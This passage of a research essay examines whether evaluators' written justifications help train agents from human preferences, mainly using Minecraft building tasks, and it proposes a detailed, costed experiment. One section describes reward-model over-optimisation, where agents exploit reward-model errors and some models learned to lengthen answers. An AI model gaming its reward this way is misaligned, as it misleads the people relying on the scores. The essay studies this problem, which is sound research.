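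It makes sense that marks would help with a 774-word review that is mostly irrelevant, but not with a 19-word snippet. The poor result for SST may also have occurred because a program derived the marks from people's ratings of individual phrases. A five-minute Minecraft video is more like the long review, which is mildly encouraging for using marks there.

However, the gains are probably larger than a working system would achieve. The model received human marks on the test examples too, whereas a deployed model would have to find the evidence itself. The amount of marking can also give away the answer. In E-SNLI, people marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other and 16% when the two were unrelated.

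A clear advantage of marks over free text is that they always point to something in the input. An evaluator can mark an irrelevant moment, but can't mark a gate that doesn't exist. But marks are bad at recording absence. When a Wikipedia comment contained no attack, the correct response was to mark nothing, which gave the model almost no information. Similarly, "The player never built a gate" is easy to write but has no obvious place in the video to mark. Marks also can't suggest what the player should have done instead. Asking evaluators for both a sentence and a time in the video would combine the strengths of text and marks.

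A low score isn't enough reason to reject somebody's marks, because the test measures how the marked text affects the model's output, which may not reflect why the person made their judgment. In five of the six datasets, the human marks had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with simpler, less accurate models, so a developer could reach a different conclusion about the same evaluator by changing the model.

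### Bias in the text and in its writers

Longer justifications contain more atomic reasons. If each reason counts equally in training, an evaluator who lists six has three times the influence of one who lists two, even if they don't feel more strongly. A simple fix is to give every comparison the same total weight and divide that weight among its reasons.

A filter that rewards completeness may also favour text written by a language model. In the Prolific study, machine-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, while human ones kept 31%. The machine-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human ones. Training on such text could lose the unusual opinions that made human evaluators worth asking.

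A confident tone can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged answers that language models wrote in more and less assertive styles. Assertiveness distorted people's judgments of how many errors the answers contained, and people preferred the assertive answers. The experiment didn't test justifications, but a person screening them might well be affected in the same way, and believe "the left house is clearly wrong for this village" sooner than "I think the left house looks a bit out of place". A developer can test this by writing the same justification in both styles and checking whether the two versions pass screening equally often.

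Evaluators may also be too kind. Milani and colleagues think their evaluators may have written more positively because they knew the videos came from players in a competition. According to *Bridging the Gap*, people who give feedback to a learning agent tend to praise it much more than they criticize it, which can lead the agent to avoid its real goal.

Order seems to be less of a problem, at least for written answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators used a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). The average was −0.003, and even the most lopsided category, code, averaged only −0.128. Wang and colleagues note that differences in which models' answers came first could explain a gap that small. The average could still be near zero if some annotators favoured the first answer and others favoured the second. To check for this in Minecraft, a developer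 could count how often each evaluator chooses left or right, then show a few pairs again with the sides swapped.

Evaluators may take their reasons from the wording of the form. For example, "Behaved like a bot", from one of the four printed justifications, resembles a question on every form about which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player". Comparing forms could help measure this effect, because the waterfall form includes a question about which player moved more efficiently and the house form doesn't. If evaluators mentioned efficiency much more often for waterfalls, the question might have prompted them, although efficient movement also matters more on a mountain. A cleaner test would have half of the evaluators write their reasons before seeing the questions.

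### Reasons from five countries

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, might show how language or culture affects people's reasons, which the Minecraft data can't. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds are in languages other than English. For about 103,000 comparisons (44%), people also explained their choice in writing. The researchers trained the annotators, tested their attention and had people audit the explanations.

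Their main analysis is about choices and doesn't compare the explanations between countries. Any differences found in such a comparison might have causes other than culture. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, annotators for the multilingual questions most often gave answers near the middle of the scale, while the other groups often gave −2 or 2. But a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently. The multilingual questions may also have been easier.

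In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied a great deal within each country, so a country should not be treated as having a single taste. The 21 language models the researchers tested did not vary much in their values, and when the models answered in English, those values matched only 41% of people's preferences.

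An evaluator's written reason can reveal that they wanted something none of the options offered, so deleting reasons that mention something missing from the options can discard useful information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One person might want an answer that affirms their faith, while another wants a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the first person's choice can't reveal what they wanted, but their explanation can. Similarly, a Minecraft evaluator might write that neither house belongs in a desert.

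### Training evaluators and rewording the question

A developer can try to prevent bad justifications by training evaluators or asking a better question, but either can also change what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) changed people's choices on purpose. They taught people the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination, then had them compare short stretches of driving.

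The vehicles can reasonably be compared by the total points each one collected, which is the comparison that the standard Bradley–Terry reward model assumes. They can also be compared by how far each vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones, which the researchers call regret. The two methods can conflict because a bad decision can have a good outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

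One experiment varied only the question people answered. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes moved choices significantly towards the points model (p < 0.05). The question about decisions had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to produce a third kind of judgment instead moved choices significantly towards the regret model.

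Training people to compare the paths in a particular way had a stronger effect. Groups of ten moved significantly towards whichever method they had learned (p < 0.01). Closer agreement with the model didn't always improve the result, since reward functions learned from the group trained to count points led to comparatively poor driving. When people learned a method in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game, training in counting points still had an effect, but training in regret had none, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

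These are small groups playing simple games, and nobody wrote justifications. But the distinction between judging decisions and judging results also appears in the Minecraft text. The evaluator who preferred the player on the right because it "seemed to know how to navigate", even though it hadn't finished the task, was judging its decisions or skill rather than its result. The instructions asked which player was more successful at completing the task, while the final question asked which was better overall. Two evaluators could watch the same videos and disagree, yet both be right about the question they thought they were answering. A developer who finds a justification that seems contradictory should check the wording of the form before blaming the evaluator.

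People may also judge differently when they believe their answers will train an AI system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people did so, sometimes overriding their own opinion to teach the system a norm. Telling evaluators that an agent will learn from their reasons might therefore make those reasons more useful but their preferences less typical.

### What strict filters throw away

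The argument for strict filters is that bad reasons can harm the models trained on them, as Just and colleagues found when they used shuffled and reversed reasons. If most of the text on a platform comes from language models, keeping everything would also defeat the purpose of paying people. A developer with far more data than they need can accept losing some good justifications along with the bad.

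However, a filter can mistake an unusual opinion for an error. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses its predecessor's filter to remove outlying judgments and pairs on which annotators disagree widely. Wang and colleagues explain that such disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Oversights are a good reason to drop a pair, but subjectivity is not a good reason on tasks without a clear measure of success, because taste is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

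Suppose five people use that scale to compare an inventive house with one that matches its village. Their scores are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favour the matching house, and the average is 0. The filter keeps the three most similar scores, 1, 2 and 2, whose average of 1.67 rounds to 2. It discards the scores and reasons of the two people who preferred the inventive house, so the filtered data show a clear preference for the matching house even though the group was divided.

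Filtering for good writing can unintentionally have the same effect. Imagine that 30 of 100 evaluators prefer inventive houses, and that they are more likely than the others to write in a second language. If a filter accepts 60% of their justifications and 90% of the others', their share of the justifications falls from 30% to about 22%. The remaining justifications may all be honest and well written, but they represent the 100 evaluators less accurately.

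Many judgments of the same pair make it easier to tell disagreement from error. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment. If six of them prefer a secular reply and four a religious one, and each side gives clear reasons, the four are probably not mistaken. But someone whose explanation describes an answer that isn't there has probably made an error.

It therefore seems best to remove false claims, copied text and invented reasons, but to keep clumsy sentences and minority opinions. When the text is useless but the evaluator clearly watched both videos, the developer can discard the text and keep the preference. The developer should also compare the choices of the people a filter removes with those of the people it keeps. If the two groups liked different houses, the filter has changed what the agent will learn to build.

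## What experiment would show that justifications improve an agent?

A convincing experiment would compare two agents trained with the same amount of evaluator time. One agent's evaluators would compare attempts and explain their choices, while the other's would skip the explanations and make more comparisons. New evaluators would then judge which agent does better on a fuzzy task. None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions, although several meet some.

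### What an explanation costs

The Minecraft evaluators took 5.12 minutes per comparison on average, including the time they spent writing. If one minute of that went on the justification, evaluators who write could make about 1,170 comparisons in 100 hours, and evaluators who don't could make about 1,460, or 24% more. For justifications to be worth collecting, each one would then have to help the agent at least as much as about a quarter of an extra comparison. If writing takes two minutes, that rises to almost two thirds of a comparison.

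Since the answer depends heavily on this guess, a pilot study should time the writing. The experiment should also be limited by hours rather than by number of comparisons, because people work at very different speeds. House comparisons took 375 seconds on average, with a spread of 315 seconds. Explanations can also take much less time, as in DROPJ, the racing-car method, where yes-or-no safety questions added only about half a second per comparison.

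The 2022 competition already limited human feedback and computing. Milani and colleagues report that when the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on fixed hardware for all four tasks. A test of justifications could set the same kinds of limits, but it would need more than ten hours of feedback, which is only enough for about 117 comparisons at the average speed.

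### The comparison groups

| Group | Do evaluators write reasons? | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons used | Yes | Choices and the reasons for them |
| Reasons unused | Yes | The same choices only |
| Same number of preferences | No | As many choices as above |
| More preferences | No | Extra choices made in the time saved |
| Shuffled reasons | Yes | The same choices, with reasons from other pairs |
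| Machine-written reasons | Yes | The same choices, with a language model's reasons |
| Filtered reasons | Yes | The same choices, with only the reasons that pass a check |

The experiment has seven groups but needs only two sets of human data, one collected with a text box for written reasons and one without. The experimenter should randomly assign each evaluator to one of the two.

The main comparison is between "reasons used" and "more preferences", which take the same amount of evaluator time. The "reasons used" and "reasons unused" agents are trained on the same choices, so any difference between them comes from the written reasons. Comparing "reasons unused" with the same number of preferences collected without reasons shows whether asking for an explanation makes the choices better or worse. The psychology experiments and the study of web-page relevance suggest that it could do either.

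Shuffling reasons across tasks could attach a remark about a cave to two houses, and the agent might get worse simply because it is learning nonsense. The experimenter should therefore shuffle only within a task, and only between pairs with the same result, so that "the left player" still refers to the winner. The agent can then still learn from the text that people care about roofs and matching blocks, but not which of these mattered for a particular pair. If it does equally well with shuffled reasons, a short list of what evaluators tend to mention might be enough.

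The language model that writes the machine-written reasons should see the videos and the evaluator's choice but not the evaluator's text. If a language model also tidies up the human reasons, it should be the same model with the same access to the videos. Otherwise, the human reasons could look better only because a stronger model had added to them.

A filter changes both the quality and the amount of text, so the experiment also needs a control group with the same number of reasons removed at random. The time evaluators spent on rejected answers still counts towards the budget. When Wang and colleagues at Qwen built their benchmark, they kept only examples with three to seven separate points, because more or fewer often indicated poor feedback. That seems sensible, and training agents with and without such a filter would show whether it helps.

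### Which comparisons have researchers run?

| Comparison | Published example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons used or unused | Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues at Qwen | Judged answers to prompts, not an agent acting in an environment |
| Reasons or more preferences | Just and colleagues, Holk and colleagues (in simulation) | Programs supplied the reasons, so writing took no human time |
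| Comments or preferences, with the time recorded | Hirota and colleagues | The robot arm chose among recorded movements |
| Shuffled reasons | Just and colleagues | Machine-written reasons and a machine judge |
| Asking for reasons or not | McDonnell and colleagues | Measured the judgments and trained no agent |

The NVIDIA comparison can't show the effect of asking evaluators for reasons, because all its labels came from people who had to write reasons. It shows only what happened when the reward model was also trained on those reasons.

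The shuffled text in Just and colleagues' experiment may itself have hurt performance, so an experiment should also compare shuffled reasons with no reasons. Song and colleagues' control, which stated only whether the answer was correct, is less likely to have this problem.

None of the experiments described so far compared human-written with machine-written reasons for the same choices, or filtered with unfiltered human reasons, so the table omits both comparisons.

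### When does a model need an explanation?

A correct explanation can still teach a model nothing. Hase and Bansal studied this with an artificial task in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021). A language model read a sequence of 20 numbers and had to judge whether one particular number appeared more often than another. The sequence began with a code for one of 500 hidden rules about which numbers to count, and the explanation revealed the rule.

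With 5,000 training examples and no explanations, the model was right about 62% of the time. When it could look up explanations of other examples, it was right more than 98% of the time. Without explanations, training on ten times as many examples raised accuracy only to 87%. If Minecraft justifications were anywhere near as useful, they would easily be worth a minute of writing.

But the explanations helped only under certain conditions. When there were few rules and many examples of each, the model learned the rules without explanations. When Hase and Bansal removed the code that linked examples to relevant explanations, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

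When the explanations gave only the two numbers that mattered, accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by relying on both the right pair of numbers and an irrelevant pair. This suggests that a remark about framing may not be enough to stop an agent from building taller waterfalls, because the agent also has to learn how to use the remark. ReCouPLe builds the use of reasons into training by tying each one to part of the reward.

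Hase and Bansal found no improvement on three datasets with explanations of real text, even though one had more than 549,000 explanations. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model. Newer models interpret explanations much better, but they have also already learned more, so a person has less to explain.

Justifications should help most when there are few comparisons, when evaluators care about many different things, and when their tastes are hard to guess. An experimenter could test the first condition by training agents with and without justifications on 100, 300 and 1,000 comparisons. If the benefit disappears by 1,000, justifications may still be useful for a new task with little data, but they wouldn't be worth collecting indefinitely.

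### Why a more accurate reward model isn't enough

A reward model can seem accurate because its input contains the answer. People's explanations often give away the correct label, so Hase and Bansal never gave their model the explanation for the example it was judging. In a comparison of Minecraft waterfalls, "The left player did better" also gives away the label. A reward model given this sentence can predict the evaluator's choice without learning anything about waterfalls, and it will have no such sentence when it scores a new attempt.

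Even a fair test of a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. In 2021, the team NotYourRL had an accurate reward model that didn't visibly improve its agent. The Qwen team's two reward models were about equally accurate in training but led to different creative writing scores.

Part of the explanation is that an agent searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything in the accuracy test. Past some point, pushing the score higher makes the behaviour worse, which is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this without collecting thousands of human judgments, by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This model labelled the data used to train a second reward model. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for the second model's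 scores. The gold-standard model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, this formula describes the curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the true quality and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A higher $\alpha$ means faster improvement early on, and a higher $\beta$ means errors in the reward model outweigh this improvement sooner. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

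Suppose that justifications slow the early improvement slightly but make the reward model harder to exploit. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Quality at $d = 1$ | Quality at $d = 6$ | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4, at $d = 2.7$ |
| Preferences and justifications | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2, at $d = 7.4$ |

An experimenter who stopped at $d = 1$ would conclude that justifications do slight harm. One who stopped at $d = 6$ would overestimate their benefit, because the agent trained on preferences alone would be well past its peak performance. The experimenter should instead choose a good stopping point for each agent with help from a small group of evaluators. These evaluators' time should count towards the budget, and they should not take part in the final test.

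Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias isn't enough.

More preferences don't always help. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Just and colleagues found that models trained with plain DPO got worse with more training data, perhaps because they learned to write longer answers. The preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. The "more preferences" agent therefore needs as much tuning as the one trained on justifications, or it will be too easy to beat.

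A developer also can't simply calculate how much 24% more preferences would help, so the safest way to find out is to train the agent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preferences but didn't find an explicit rule for its effect.

### New worlds and new evaluators

The final evaluators should be people who supplied none of the training data and don't know which agent is which. They also shouldn't have to write reasons, because writing may push people towards qualities that are easy to describe. If both groups of evaluators had that bias, an agent trained on justifications could win because of it. Pairs that include the random agent could still catch careless evaluators without written reasons.

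Milani and colleagues' rules for the Minecraft benchmark are a good start. Agents may see only the screen, nobody may modify the game environments, and people must make the final judgments. But the benchmark has only 11 test worlds per task, and the published comparisons probably show agents in those same worlds. Agents trained on these comparisons therefore need to be tested in new worlds, which Minecraft can easily generate.

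Some of the new worlds should require the agent to apply what it has learned to a different setting. If every training village is in a desert, preferences alone may teach an agent to build with sandstone. An evaluator who writes "it used the same blocks as its neighbours" describes a rule that also works in a snowy village with wooden houses. After that, the experimenter could try a related task, such as building a bridge in the village's style.

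The agents also have to be good enough for evaluators to compare their taste. Mirror, the agent that learned Minecraft's controls by itself, didn't build a successful house in any of its test worlds, and evaluators will mostly rate a comparison between two agents that can't build a house as a draw. The experiment could instead start from hand-written building scripts like those of GoUp, the 2022 winner, and let the reward model choose the location and materials. This would test less of the agent's behaviour, but it would let evaluators judge differences in taste.

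### How many judgments would it take?

Leave draws aside for now and suppose that evaluators prefer the agent trained on justifications with probability $p$. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgments needed is

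$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. In the 2022 evaluations, 37% of comparisons were draws, so the experimenter has to divide $n$ by 0.63. The whole collection cost about $4.87 per comparison.

| True win rate | Judgments with a winner | Comparisons, with 37% draws | Cost | Comparisons, with 60% draws |
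|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,800 | $38,000 | 12,300 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,250 | $6,100 | 1,960 |
| 60% | 194 | 310 | $1,500 | 485 |

The last column may be more realistic, because two agents that start from the same model and differ only in part of their training will probably behave more alike than the 2022 entries did, and so draw more often. Draws were also common in the competition's animal pen and house tasks, so the organisers collected more answers for them.

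A 55% win rate is also a smaller advantage than it may sound. When 37% of comparisons are draws, the better agent wins 35% overall and loses 28%.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. In practice, an evaluator who likes tall houses will tend to favour the same agent repeatedly. If each person supplies $m$ judgments with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

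$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each evaluator makes 20 judgments and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate rises by a factor of 1.95, from 1,250 to about 2,430. With five judgments per evaluator, it rises to only about 1,500. It is therefore better to recruit more evaluators and have each make fewer judgments.

Reusing the same worlds is an even bigger problem. If judgments in the same world have a correlation of 0.05, 11 worlds can't provide more information than $11/0.05 = 220$ independent judgments, no matter how many people watch the videos. 220 judgments are just enough to detect a 60% win rate but far too few to detect 55%. With 200 worlds, about 925 judgments with a winner would be enough to detect a 55% win rate, if evaluators' own tastes added no further correlation.

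Training results also vary by chance, so one agent per group isn't enough. Suppose the true win rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points across pairs of training runs. With five pairs, this adds a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.8 points from having only 783 judgments. More evaluators can't reduce this error, so the experimenter has to train more agents, which is a good reason to run the first test on a task where training takes little compute.

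The 2022 evaluations cost about $54 per hour of evaluators' time. At that rate, two training collections of 100 hours each would cost about $10,900, and the main test would add $6,100. Five further comparisons between groups, each large enough to detect a 60% win rate, would bring the total to about $24,500. This total excludes computing, staff and the extra judgments needed to allow for correlation, but it is still modest for a research laboratory. The experimenter could save money by running only the main test and the "reasons unused" group first.

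### Deciding in advance what would count

With seven groups and several tasks, some comparison will probably favour justifications by chance. Before collecting any data, the experimenter should therefore specify one main comparison, the training method, the stopping rule and how to handle draws. The table gives one reasonable way to read the possible results.

| Result in the final test | Conclusion |
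|---|---|
| "Reasons used" beats "more preferences" | The proposal works, at least for this task and method |
| "Reasons used" beats "reasons unused" but not "more preferences" | The text is informative, but evaluators' time is better spent on comparisons |
| "Reasons used" doesn't beat "reasons unused" | This counts against training on the text |
| "Reasons unused" beats the same number of preferences | Asking for reasons improves the choices, whether or not anyone trains on the text |
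| Shuffled reasons do as well as the originals | The agent doesn't need to know which reason belongs to which choice |
| Machine-written reasons do as well as human ones | Paying people to write reasons is unnecessary |
| The reward model is more accurate but the agent is no better | This counts against the proposal |

An experiment can support a conclusion of "no better" or "as well" only if it was large enough to detect a difference that matters. If each agent wins half of 783 independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. This would be good evidence against a 55% win rate, but justifications could still have a small benefit. With only 100 judgments, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%, so a 55% win rate would still be plausible.

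A negative result would also apply mainly to the method tested. Li and colleagues found that copying human reasons worked worse than matching the points in them, although both methods used the same text. A sensible experiment would therefore test two quite different methods, chosen in advance, such as a reward model that matches evaluators' points and a policy that learns to predict their comments. If both failed with capable agents and well-checked justifications, developers would have good reason to ask evaluators for more comparisons instead of written justifications.
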